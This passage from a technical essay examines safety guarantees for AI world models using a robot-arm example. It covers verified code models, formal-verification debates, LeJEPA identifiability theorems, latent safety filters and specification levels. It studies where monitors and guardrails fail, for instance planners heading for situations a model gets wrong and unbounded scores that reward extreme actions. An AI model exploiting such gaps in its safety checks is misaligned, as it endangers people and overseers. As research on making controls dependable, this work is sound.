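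In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave a language model the written rules of a game and records of a few randomly played games. The model wrote Python functions that determine which moves are legal, what each move does and when the game ends. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with each recorded move, and the language model used the error messages to revise the code until every test passed or the budget ran out. A search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. The researchers tested this agent on ten games, including four invented for the experiment. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its moves directly.

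Accuracy is lower when the program must imitate physics. *Agent2World* (2025) covers a benchmark of 18 environments in the style of MuJoCo, a simulator of robots and other mechanical systems. The better methods predicted about 91% to 92% of transitions correctly in the discrete environments and did worse in the continuous ones, which include those with quantities like the arm's angles. If errors were independent, a program that is right 91.7% of the time would complete 20 steps without an error only about 18% of the time. Programs with nearly equal accuracy also differed a lot in how useful they were to a planner.

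A world model can pass every test and still have a serious fault. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a small board game with a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without that rule can pass every test drawn from random play, and it correctly predicts over 98% of the states that the planner visits. But an agent that plans with it scored 0.404 against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 0.495 in a fair match. The program was wrong about the situations that decide the game, and a planner heads for those situations.

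Random tests miss a rule with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the probability that a single run triggers the rule and N is the number of runs. With r = 0.025, 20 games miss the rule 60% of the time and 100 games miss it 8% of the time. If the arm's cable catches in one random movement out of 1,000, 100 test movements would miss the fault with a probability of about 90%, and an engineer would need about 3,000 to reduce that to 5%. But if the pose that catches the cable is also a shortcut, the planner may run into the fault on the first day.

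The GPT-5-family models that Aguilar Martín used translated the rules they received into code, but they did not infer the missing rule when given more examples, even ones chosen to show it. Newer models may do better. Changing the tests was more effective. In another game, built so that random tests would miss an error, replacing one of 2,000 random games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the error, raising the number of mismatches from 0 in 8,156 checks to 4 in 8,190.

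"Verified" can therefore mean less in this literature than it seems to. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes programs that a language model writes from declared rules. These programs are verified before use and then return the next state exactly, but only relative to those rules. If nobody declared that gears wear out, a verified program for the arm would predict that its gears never do. A level 3 audit adds a person who knows robot arms, reads the program and asks what is missing. Automated testing can't replace this review, which becomes harder as programs get longer.

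### Learned distributions over causal models

Several models may fit the data equally well, and choosing one hides the uncertainty about which is correct. A Bayesian approach instead keeps them all and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. At level 2, a neural network learns to generate these models and their probabilities.

In one causal model of the arm, the gear is healthy and the disturbance never exceeds 0.004, so the 20-step plan is safe. In another, a worn gear pushes the link 0.006 further towards the person at every step, and the arm ends at 1.02, so the plan fails. If the evidence leaves a 1% probability of a worn gear, the plan has a 1% probability of failure under these two models. That probability is more informative than a single predicted position of 0.9.

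People check such a system by supplying hypotheses. For example, a mechanic can write down the worn-gear model and look up the probability the network assigns to it. If that probability is 0.01% where the evidence supports 1%, the reported risk is a hundred times too low, and the mechanic has found a fault without reading the network's weights. But this check covers only hypotheses that somebody thought of, and it requires an independent estimate of the right probability. Dalrymple also concedes in the thesis that exact reasoning over such models may be intractable, so the network's probabilities will be approximate.

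A cautious verifier could require a plan to be safe under every model to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.1%. This protects against ordinary doubt, but not against a network that is confidently wrong. The verifier would sensibly reject the 20-step plan if the network gave the worn gear a probability of 1%, but it would still accept the plan if the network wrongly gave the worn gear 0.01%.

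### Models derived from physics

A proof of abstraction shows that a simple model allows every behaviour that a more detailed model allows. For the arm, suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the controller corrects the link's speed at the start of each step. If friction and load produce an unexpected torque of at most 0.8 newton-metres on a link with an inertia of 1 kg·m², the angle can be off by at most ½ × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.004 radians at the end of the step. The disturbance limit on the card now follows from mechanics and two measurements, so an engineer who fits a lighter link can see that the limit has to change.

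Level 4 requires a chain of such proofs down to fundamental physics, and people disagree about whether anyone could build it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) denies that physics, chemistry and biology have anything like complete symbolic rule sets. Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the papers that Dickson criticises, replied in the comments that the known laws of particle physics and gravity already cover everything in ordinary experience. He added that each engineering discipline has its own formal models, and that researchers are translating some of this theory into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

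Other commenters then argued about the steps in between. One said physicists know how each simplified theory follows from the one beneath it, and how accurately. Another replied that these approximations are local, that engineers mostly rely on measurements, and that nobody could use quantum field theory alone to predict how water freezes under pressure. The first commenter accepted that physicists can currently calculate directly from quarks for only about two protons and neutrons, so even an oxygen nucleus, which has 16, is far beyond them.

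For verification, the second commenter has the stronger case. A formal proof needs every step written out with its error, so a general belief that the steps exist is not enough. Proofs that start from rigid-body mechanics are realistic for a machine like the arm. A model built this way rests on measurements that experts have checked, which makes it a well-supported level 3 model but not a level 4 one.

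### People as sets of possible behaviours

A causal model of the robot arm does not predict what the person next to it will do. A nondeterministic model instead lists what the person might do, without assigning probabilities, and a plan must be safe for every possibility on the list. The plan remains safe if people change their habits as they get used to the robot, as long as the list includes their new behaviour.

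This approach is cautious, which limits how much of a plan the verifier can certify. The limit of θ0 = 1 assumed that the person stands still. Suppose instead that the edge of the person's space can move towards the arm by up to 0.03 radians per step. After t steps the edge may be at 1 − 0.03t, while the arm may be at 0.5 + 0.024t. The two can meet after just over nine steps, so the verifier can certify 9 steps of the plan instead of 20. If the edge can move by up to 0.1 radians per step, the verifier can certify 4.

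If the person may step anywhere within the arm's reach at any moment, the verifier can't certify even a plan that holds the arm still, because the person might walk into it. A better specification could let the verifier certify that plan. Dalrymple's thesis suggests limiting the probability of harm to anyone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Holding the arm still would meet this specification, but nearly any useful movement near the person would not.

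Engineers can recover some plans by making the set smaller. A barrier that stops the arm when somebody crosses it physically removes the dangerous positions, but safety then depends on the barrier. An assumed limit on people's speed, based on how fast they walk, removes others, but a stumbling person may exceed it. Probabilities can also help where evidence supports them. If sudden steps towards the arm happen in at most 1% of tasks, a plan that is safe in all other cases is safe with a probability of at least 99%. This is why Dalrymple's thesis calls for a modelling framework that handles both kinds of uncertainty.

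### The objection that the world is too complex

Dickson's essay argues in detail against building such models. Its central claim is that proofs apply to symbols and never to the world. NASA's engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the programs would not fail because of their own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, which means verification does not address the other 80% or so.

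The biological examples are harder for advocates of proof to defend. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines for synthesising DNA with a guaranteed limit on the risk of harmful use. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation modelled one minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 simulated minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions is just as far off. A Google team spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly compares the demand for such guarantees to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

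Advocates can reply that the model needs only enough detail for the specification and may err on the side of caution. This reply works well for the arm, whose card leaves out nearly everything about the room. It also answers part of the DNA example. One commenter notes that the proposals include synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which requires comparing sequences but not simulating bodies. A synthesiser limited to sequences already known to be harmless would be safer still, but researchers who need new sequences couldn't use it.

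The reply fails when the specification covers harm of any kind. Another commenter on Dickson's essay gave an example from software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a model of every such server. A cautious model of all possible side effects would forbid almost everything, as the model of the unpredictable person did.

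Advocates also expect AI to do much of the modelling. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs but doubts that it will help much with models. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, so Dickson thinks that an AI at the level of a human expert would not be enough, and that waiting for a superhuman one would take too long. Dickson underestimates what many fast, cheap AI experts could do where the main constraint is labour, and code world models show that writing down known rules already takes little effort. The argument is much stronger where knowledge is missing, because reasoning cannot replace measurements that nobody has taken. Aguilar Martín's experiments support this on a small scale, since the language models encoded the rules they had but did not discover the missing one.

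The last reply, which Dalrymple and colleagues give to doubts about assumptions in general, is that a world model at least makes assumptions explicit. The complexity of biology also limits testing. Explicit models are therefore no worse off than the alternatives, but it doesn't follow that anyone can build one good enough for a given task. A developer without an adequate model should get no certificate, even if that seems unfair compared with testing.

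Dickson raises a further problem that a better model would not solve. Even if a proof about a machine is correct, a buyer must know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. The user of an online chatbot can't check this at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection. An ordinary maintenance contract can cover that for one robot arm in one laboratory, but inspection becomes a serious obstacle when the system runs on somebody else's computers.

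The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks than their language suggests. Dickson allows for guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend limited periods of deployment. The ARIA thesis also restricts its early applications to problems that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", such as power grids and supply chains. It also lists robots in human environments, although the people there meet those conditions much less easily than the robots do.

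## Checking what a learned latent state represents

To apply the limit on θ0 to a JEPA's latent state, someone first has to work out how the latent numbers depend on the angle. The latent state may omit θ0, or mix it with θ1 or with the brightness of the lamp. Even if it contains both angles exactly, they may be in rotated form, so that no single entry equals θ0.

Accurate predictions don't show what each entry of a latent state represents. Suppose one encoder outputs (θ0, θ1) and another outputs (θ0 + θ1, θ1). Both outputs contain the full pose, and the arm's dynamics can be written equally accurately in either form. But a rule that the first entry must not exceed 1 can give different results for the same pose. The short way to the cup ended at θ0 = 1.3 and θ1 = −0.8. The first encoder outputs 1.3 as its first entry, which breaks the rule, while the second outputs 0.5, which satisfies it.

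Identifiability would rule out such surprises, because it means that training must recover the true variables up to a stated ambiguity. Without it, engineers rely on linear probes, which estimate a variable from the latent state using a linear formula fitted to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the relation held for those examples, but doesn't explain why it should hold for the next encoder or for poses outside the test set. A theorem could explain this, but only if the world has some helpful structure. Klindt and colleagues note that many different sets of variables fit the data equally well if we know only that the variables are independent and that an unknown nonlinear process turned them into images.

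### The world that the LeJEPA theorem assumes

Klindt and colleagues find the extra structure in how variables change over time. They study LeJEPA, a JEPA training method that Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025. The world has N true variables, written as a list z, such as the arm's two angles. An unknown process g turns z into an image, and the encoder f turns the image into a latent state. The theorems concern the combined map h = f ∘ g, which leads from the true angles to the latent state. The general class of worlds rests on three assumptions:

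- Independence: the variables are independent of each other, and each one changes independently of the rest.
- Stationarity: both observations in a training pair come from the same distribution.
- Additive noise: zᵢ′ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ does not depend on zᵢ.

The first theorem needs a more specific world, in which every variable follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution and moves according to

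z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is standard normal noise and the same ρ, between 0 and 1, applies to every variable. With ρ = 0.9, an angle of 1 moves to 0.9 on average, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.44. This describes an arm that drifts at random around its central pose. It doesn't describe an arm that is reaching for a cup, because its shoulder and elbow then move together.

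### Why training favours a linear map

LeJEPA is trained with two objectives. The first minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², which brings the latent states of paired observations closer together. The second, SIGReg, pushes the distribution of latent states towards a standard normal one, which prevents collapse to a constant. Because a standard normal distribution has fixed variance in each latent entry, the first objective amounts to making each entry as correlated as possible with its value in the paired observation.

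Which functions of the angles stay most correlated? The proof answers this with Hermite polynomials, of which the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They can represent any function of a Gaussian variable with finite variance, much as pure tones can represent a sound. On average, one transition multiplies the polynomial of degree k by ρᵏ. For degree 2 this takes one line, since the expected value of z′² − 1 is

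ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

Polynomials of different degrees do not correlate with each other across the pair. If wₖ is the share of a latent entry's variance at degree k, the entry's correlation is therefore

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

The entry's correlation equals ρ only if w₁ = 1, meaning the entry is a linear function of the true variables. If ρ = 0.9, an entry that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882, so removing the quadratic part improves the training objective.

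This gives Theorem 1. The loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that minimum exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). At the minimum, the latent state also changes over time by the same rule as z.

Both objectives are necessary. In one simulation, g rotated each point around the origin by an angle that depended on the point's distance from the origin. The resulting spiral was badly scrambled but still perfectly Gaussian, so only the first objective could undo the scrambling. But when the researchers gave SIGReg half the total weight, the encoder learned nothing useful. With suitable settings, a linear formula recovered up to 2,048 simulated variables, accounting for more than 99.9% of their variance (R² above 0.999). These larger simulations used encoders whose structure matched the scrambling, which isn't possible with real images.

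### When the variables are not Gaussian

Theorem 2 is the converse: within the general class of worlds, the guarantee of a linear map holds only if the variables are Gaussian. For a variable with density p, the most predictable function φ solves

K(pφ′)′ / p = −λφ

where K is the strength of the noise and λ the rate at which φ becomes unpredictable. If φ is a straight line, the left side is proportional to (log p)′. That derivative must then be linear in z, so log p is a parabola and p is Gaussian. For other distributions, φ still rises or falls steadily but is curved. The latent state would then be a rotated mixture of distorted angles, and a straight limit on θ0 would become a curved boundary in it.

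Klindt and colleagues tested this on 64 × 64 pixel images of the simulated arm. When they sampled the angles from the Gaussian process, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. They also took image pairs, 1 to 64 frames apart, from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm. With these pairs, R² never exceeded 0.5.

The figure of 0.5 measures how well the angles predict the latent state. A safety check has to do the reverse and read the angles from the latent state, and those results were better. The best scores were 0.80 for the shoulder, at a gap of eight frames, and 0.87 for the elbow, at a gap of sixteen. The elbow's score was about zero with adjacent frames.

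These scores still leave large errors. The angles in the test poses had a standard deviation of 1 radian, so an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of √0.05 ≈ 0.22 radians, and an R² of 0.80 means about 0.45 radians. An engineer who wants a margin of two typical errors would have to stop the arm when the estimated θ0 reaches 0.55 radians with the first encoder and about 0.1 radians with the second.

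The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian angles. The policy preferred two elbow positions and moved the joints at different rates, so it violated several assumptions at once. The researchers also tested every encoder on Gaussian poses, some of which the policy may seldom have visited. A cleaner simulation varied only the shape of the distribution, and linear recovery was best when the distribution was Gaussian.

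The paper's practical advice is to collect training data with a nearly even random walk. An arm next to a person must not move this way, since about 16% of standard normal angles exceed 1. Ghosh raises the same problem for industrial plants, where the most informative conditions are faults and exceeded limits, which a prudent operator won't produce. An engineer could collect the data with nobody in the room, but then the images wouldn't show how a person moves.

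### A limit on a rotated state

Suppose training succeeds perfectly and Q turns the state by 90 degrees, so that (θ0, θ1) becomes (−θ1, θ0). The pose z = (2, 0) has θ0 = 2, which is past the limit of 1, and its latent state is (0, 2). An engineer who assumes that the first latent entry is θ0 and requires it to be at most 1 will accept this unsafe pose. The engineer will also reject z = (0, −2), whose latent state is (2, 0), although the first link is safely at 0.

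More training data won't help, because the loss is the same for every Q. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights may produce different rotations, so a rule that worked for one encoder can fail for its replacement.

Theorem 4 shows that if rotating the state never changes the cost, ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every rotation R, then planning in the latent space gives the same best plan at the same cost as planning with the true variables. This condition holds for a cost that depends only on the distance from the origin, but not for a guardrail on θ0, because the guardrail depends on one particular direction in the state space.

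The paper's appendix also includes linear and quadratic costs with weights specified in the learned coordinates. With such a cost, the planner finds the best plan for some cost on the true variables, but possibly not the one the engineer intended. After the 90-degree turn, for example, a penalty on large values of the first latent entry discourages negative θ1 and ignores θ0.

Goals given as images avoid this problem. The encoder turns an image of the goal pose z* into Qz*, and because ‖Qz − Qz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖, the planner can measure the distance to the goal without Q. Klindt and colleagues checked this by drawing straight lines in latent space between 30 pairs of start and goal images. The resulting paths through the joint angles were about as short as direct ones when the encoder was trained on Gaussian samples, and longer when it was trained on the policy's trajectories. Rotation would also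 preserve distances to images of forbidden poses, but each image marks a single point, whereas θ0 ≤ 1 divides the whole space into allowed and forbidden regions.

To enforce that limit, an engineer has to find Q. In the exact case, N labelled states are enough if none of them is a linear combination of the others. For the arm, the pose (1, 0) produces the latent state (0, 1) and the pose (0, 1) produces (−1, 0), and these two latent states are the columns of Q. For other poses, the engineer puts the labelled states into the columns of a matrix Z and their latent states into the columns of Ĥ, then calculates Q = ĤZ⁻¹. The engineer then knows that θ0 is the second latent entry and can apply the limit there.

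This is easy for an arm whose joints contain angle sensors. In general, the engineer must measure every true variable reliably, and so must first list those variables. Real encoders are also inexact, so the engineer would need many more labels and would get only an estimate of Q.

### What the approximate guarantee leaves open

Theorem 3 covers training that falls short of the minimum. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best value for a linear map with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the covariance matrix of the latent state is from the identity. Then there is an orthogonal Q for which

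E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

D bounds the nonlinear part of the latent state, and the squared term bounds the distortion of the linear part. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = ε = 0.01, D is about 0.056 and the mean squared error is at most about 0.06.

A mean squared error only loosely limits the error in any single case. By Markov's inequality, a mean squared error of 0.06 allows a probability of up to 6% that the error exceeds 1 (one radian for the arm) and up to 24% that it exceeds 0.5. The inequality gives no information about thresholds of 0.24 or less, so it cannot support the margin of 0.08 that the earlier proof for the arm depended on.

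The average also covers all poses, and only about 16% of them are unsafe (θ0 above 1). If the large errors all fell on unsafe poses, up to 38% of those poses could have an error of more than a radian without violating the bound. The engineer also needs to know ρ, which is a property of the world. If ρ is 0.99, as it might be for video frames taken close together, the same δ and ε allow a mean squared error of 0.77.

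Klindt and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean. The check covers the chain of reasoning, but it takes some standard results as axioms because Lean's mathematical library lacks them or states them in a different form. These axioms include the rule that a transition multiplies each Hermite polynomial by ρᵏ, the facts about Gaussian densities behind Theorem 2, and the step in Theorem 3 that splits the error into its linear and nonlinear parts. Most of the axioms are classical and very likely correct, but much of the argument depends on them, and Lean does not check whether they are stated correctly.

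A more serious doubt is whether real variables are Gaussian. The paper argues that quantities which add up many small effects tend to be, and that a Gaussian assumes the least beyond a given mean and variance. It acknowledges that these arguments aren't evidence, but says that Theorem 3 doesn't need them and that the guarantee "degrades gracefully" when the assumptions hold only approximately. This overstates Theorem 3, which relaxes the two training objectives but still assumes that the variables are Gaussian. The appendix confirms that the proof uses this assumption in two essential ways. For variables that are only roughly Gaussian, the support comes from simulations.

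Engineers who work with reduced-order models would want a stronger guarantee than Theorem 3 provides. Ghosh criticizes learned world models in general for lacking error bounds, but doesn't discuss this theorem. Theorem 3 partly addresses the criticism by deriving a bound from the structure of the problem. But the bound is an average over encodings, so a controller can't use it to determine whether the current image is one of the bad cases. Ghosh points out that even eigenfaces, a face-recognition method from 1991, could reject an image it couldn't reconstruct from its learned patterns. A JEPA doesn't reconstruct images, so it would need an extra decoder for such a test.

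The theorems also concern the encoder, not the predicted effects of actions. Theorem 1 recovers how the variables drift without commands, and Theorem 4 takes the true effect of each action as given. An encoder could therefore represent θ0 perfectly while the predictor misjudges what a motor command does to it, and such errors can build up over a plan of many steps. The researchers found that adding a predictor to the training barely changed how well the variables were recovered, but that predictor received no actions. They leave the identifiability of action-conditioned dynamics to future work.

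### What the sensors do not show

The perfect map h(z) = Qz is possible only if the image determines every variable in z, and often it doesn't. For example, an image of a closed box in the arm's hand doesn't show the box's weight, and a box weighing one kilogram instead of half a kilogram was enough to invalidate the arm's certificate.

Researchers have studied this problem with latent safety filters. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) proposed these filters for failures that are easy to see but hard to write down, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The filter estimates from the latent state whether an action will lead to failure and, if so, overrides the action. Most versions fix the constraint in advance, though *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues) lets users change it at runtime. Both kinds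 of filter can use only the information in the latent state.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2026), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish two ways a learned latent state can fail to capture a safety constraint. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, the observations reveal a failure once it happens, but not that it is coming.

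In an experiment on the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, the filter did so in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

To test the prediction gap, the researchers had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. They ran 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded the spill probability the model predicted just before each one. The model that used only a camera predicted less than 20% in more than half of the trials. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

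Ordinary accuracy scores can hide both gaps. In the wax task, a classifier that used the encoded camera image was right 87% of the time, but most examples were safe. When safe and unsafe examples counted equally, its accuracy fell to 63%. Kim and colleagues therefore measure mutual information, which is how much an observation reduces uncertainty about whether the state is safe. They estimated it at 22% of the maximum for the ordinary camera and 80% for the infrared one.

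This measure doesn't detect a prediction gap. The camera scored 96% in the rice task because spilled rice is easy to see. To find the gap, the researchers had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted outcome with the real one. The models with and without touch scored almost the same overall, but where they disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Without an infrared camera, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual information stayed low, at 15%, and the filter acted earlier and at less consistent temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still didn't accurately represent how hot the wax was.

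For the rice, the researchers made the filter more cautious by using conformal prediction on recorded spills to set its threshold, aiming for a spill rate of about 12%. With either model, the robot then spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, which is harmless to tilt, the filter allowed the movement in 60% of trials using the model with touch and 18% using the camera-only model. A more cautious filter can compensate for information the model lacks, but the robot then refuses many safe actions.

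### What the encoder discards

An encoder can also lose information that the sensors supply. When Klindt and colleagues gave an encoder M outputs for eight true variables, with M less than eight, it kept M of the variables almost intact and recovered the rest poorly. The paper does not establish what determines which variables are kept, so θ0 might be among those lost. Engineers can detect the shortage without labels by adding outputs until the trained encoder no longer uses all of them equally. This reveals the number of variables but does not identify them.

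How fast a variable changes also affects whether the model learns it. Suppose the arm's angle has ρ = 0.99 and the position of a person's hand has ρ = 0.97. The squared angle has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98 across a pair, which is higher than the hand's. Training may therefore use an output for the squared angle, which adds nothing useful, and drop the hand. This kind of substitution occurred in the researchers' simulations, and the theory predicts it when one variable loses its correlation more than twice as fast as another.

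How much such a loss matters depends on what the missing quantity does next, according to Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*. They construct a system with a visible quantity x₁ and a hidden one x₂, whose encoder outputs only x₁. For the arm, x₁ could be θ0 measured from the base, and x₂ the distance by which a loose base has slipped towards the person. Let the true safety value be

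S = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂

with anything below 0 unsafe. Both x₁ and the motor command stay at 0. If the base hasn't slipped at all, S remains 1 forever. If it starts with a slip of 0.1 that grows in proportion to its size as 0.1eᵗ, S becomes negative after about three seconds.

The latent state is 0 throughout in both cases, and the latent world model predicts this with zero error. No monitor that receives only latent states and commands can distinguish the two cases, however much history it stores, and no safety certificate based on the latent state can exist. Even perfect accuracy at predicting its own latent states therefore doesn't show that a JEPA is safe, because it puts no limit on the possible danger.

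The impossibility holds only if a hidden quantity leaves no trace in the latent state, keeps growing and reduces safety without limit. If a bolt stops the slip before it has reduced S by more than 0.5, a cautious rule of keeping x₁ at or below 0.5 works again. If the slip corrects itself, its effect is also limited.

For such cases, Mootz and colleagues prove a bound on true safety:

S ≥ −(Lγ/α + F)

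Here γ is the largest error of the latent model, L is the steepest slope of the latent safety function, and α sets how quickly that function may fall towards the limit. The first margin therefore covers prediction errors. The second, F, is the fibre defect, which measures how far true safety can drop between a reference state and other reachable states that share its latent state. The latent safety function must also not overstate safety at the reference states. Since the bound is negative, the filter can guarantee S ≥ 0 only if its own limit includes both margins.

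For linear systems, an engineer can test whether a finite margin exists before training any filter. Under some technical conditions, one exists exactly when safety doesn't depend on anything that grows over time and is invisible to the encoder. The calculation is short, but it requires the equations of the physical system, and a team may have chosen a learned model because it didn't have them.

The researchers then estimated both margins for small learned encoders of a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track. They trained 30 plain encoders and 30 that were also required to make the cart's position readable from the latent state. This requirement reduced the typical fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03. Allowing for both margins left some usable track for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement, and for none of the 29 plain encoders that passed an initial driving test.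 This difference could not be seen in the latent model's error, which was slightly larger on average for the encoders with the requirement.

Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track, so these results concern what one could certify rather than how the systems behaved. The count of 29 depends on α and drops to 3 at the lowest value tested. Because the estimates come from samples, they can show that an encoder is useless but can't certify that one is good.

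The added requirement resembles LeCun's suggestion of extra outputs for variables known to matter. In both cases, someone must name the variable and supply its true value during training. The cartpole encoders also received the physical state as input, which an encoder that works from images does not have. For the arm, the joint sensors could provide θ0 as a training label. They could also measure θ0 while the arm is running, but only for the current pose, so a planner has to read θ0 for future poses from the latent states it predicts.

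## Writing the safety condition

Even if an engineer can read θ0 reliably from every predicted latent state, someone still has to write down what must not happen. In guaranteed-safe AI, the condition is a formula that a plan meets or fails. In objective-driven AI, it is a cost function whose value the planner keeps low.

### A formula and a cost for the same limit

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications in a temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time. In one such language, probabilistic computation tree logic, the limit for the arm could be

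P≥0.999 [ G≤20 (θ0 ≤ 1) ]

The condition requires that, with a probability of at least 0.999, the first link stays at or below 1 radian at every step from now until step 20. The G stands for "globally", meaning at every step. The slow movement with a disturbance of at most 0.004 meets this condition, because the verifier proved that it never passes the limit. With a disturbance of up to 0.01 that averages zero, the verifier could prove only a probability of 0.918, so it can't certify the plan.

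The guardrail term in the cup example added 10 for every predicted step past the limit. This cost combines a violation's probability with its duration. Suppose a jerky plan has a 1 in 200 chance of crossing the limit for a single step, while a smooth plan has a 1 in 4,000 chance of jamming the arm beyond the limit for all 20 steps. The expected guardrail cost is 0.05 for both, so an average-case planner treats them as equally safe. But the probability of staying within the limit is 0.995 for the jerky plan, which fails the formula, and 0.99975 for the smooth plan, which passes.

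A designer can fix this by penalizing a plan only once if it ever crosses the limit. The expected penalty is then proportional to the probability of crossing, provided the state records whether a crossing has happened. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly count bounded reward functions as a special case of safety specifications. Specifications can also express conditions that rewards typically can't. Some are counterfactual, such as whether the person would have been unharmed if the arm had stayed still. Others compare several runs, such as a requirement that the arm move the same way whoever is standing there.

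In his slides *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) asks for reasoning that works with gradient-based learning, which he sums up as "No symbols, no logic". A planner can still use temporal formulas in continuous form, although this phrase seems to exclude them. For example, θ0 never passes 1 exactly when the smallest value of 1 − θ0 along the plan is at least 0, and that value changes continuously with θ0. The notation is therefore a smaller obstacle than reading θ0 from the latent state.

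### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The last column shows how each level applies to the arm.

| Level | Kind of specification | Version for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate safety by intuition | Five people watch recordings and say whether the arm seems safe |
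| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | "Don't get too close to anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties | θ0 ≤ 1 at every step |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states | The arm never touches anything that a network classifies as a person |
| 5 | A combination of parts that AI writes and people audit | Audited clauses for reach, speed and grip |
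| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive properties | A full definition of the injuries a robot arm can cause |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | No known example |

A higher level covers more but isn't necessarily more dependable in practice. The level 3 condition is narrow, and anyone can check it. The level 4 condition still applies when the person moves, but it depends on a classifier. Engineers who design controllers routinely write level 3 conditions, for example to keep a drone inside a safe region.

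The scale doesn't include guardrail costs. A hand-written cost term on θ0, where a network computes θ0 from the latent state, is closest to level 4. A trained score for something like empathy is closer to level 1 or 2, because it relies on human ratings or a black box instead of a definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the system can fully satisfy, which relieves the pressure to optimise. This requirement rules out unbounded scores. If the arm earned a higher score for every extra centimetre between itself and the person, a planner could always gain by adding distance, perhaps by pushing the person away.

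The score needs an upper bound, but a bound alone does not remove the incentive to keep raising the score. For example, 1 − 2^(−distance) stays below 1 but always increases with distance, so a planner can always improve its score by adding more distance. Similarly, a planner that maximises the probability of safety may take extreme measures to raise it from 0.9995 to 0.9999. The threshold of 0.999 in the formula removes that incentive because both probabilities already exceed it.

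### The fixed cost and the critic

The design in LeCun's 2022 paper protects the intrinsic cost from both training and outside modification. The critic stays trainable and, according to the slides, also implements subgoals. This split prevents training from gradually weakening the guardrail term, which might happen if the term were trainable and the arm often completed its task by leaning past θ0 = 1.

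The fixed term protects only against states that the planner simulates. The arm plans four steps ahead, so a plan could end with the link at 0.95 and still turning quickly towards the person, then violate the limit at step five. The intrinsic cost never receives that fifth state, so only the critic can penalise the plan. But if the arm has never crossed the limit, every guardrail cost in memory is 0, and the critic has no example of the danger to learn from. Engineers could add violations from a simulator, if they trust it, or extend the planning horizon, though that lets prediction errors build up.

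A hard-wired cost also makes mistakes hard to correct. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the architecture, notes that people can change what motivates the system only through the configurator. If somebody typed 1.1 instead of 1 into the guardrail, the configurator could raise the term's weight but not correct the number. An engineer would have to stop the arm and install a new cost module.

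### Submission and empathy as guardrails

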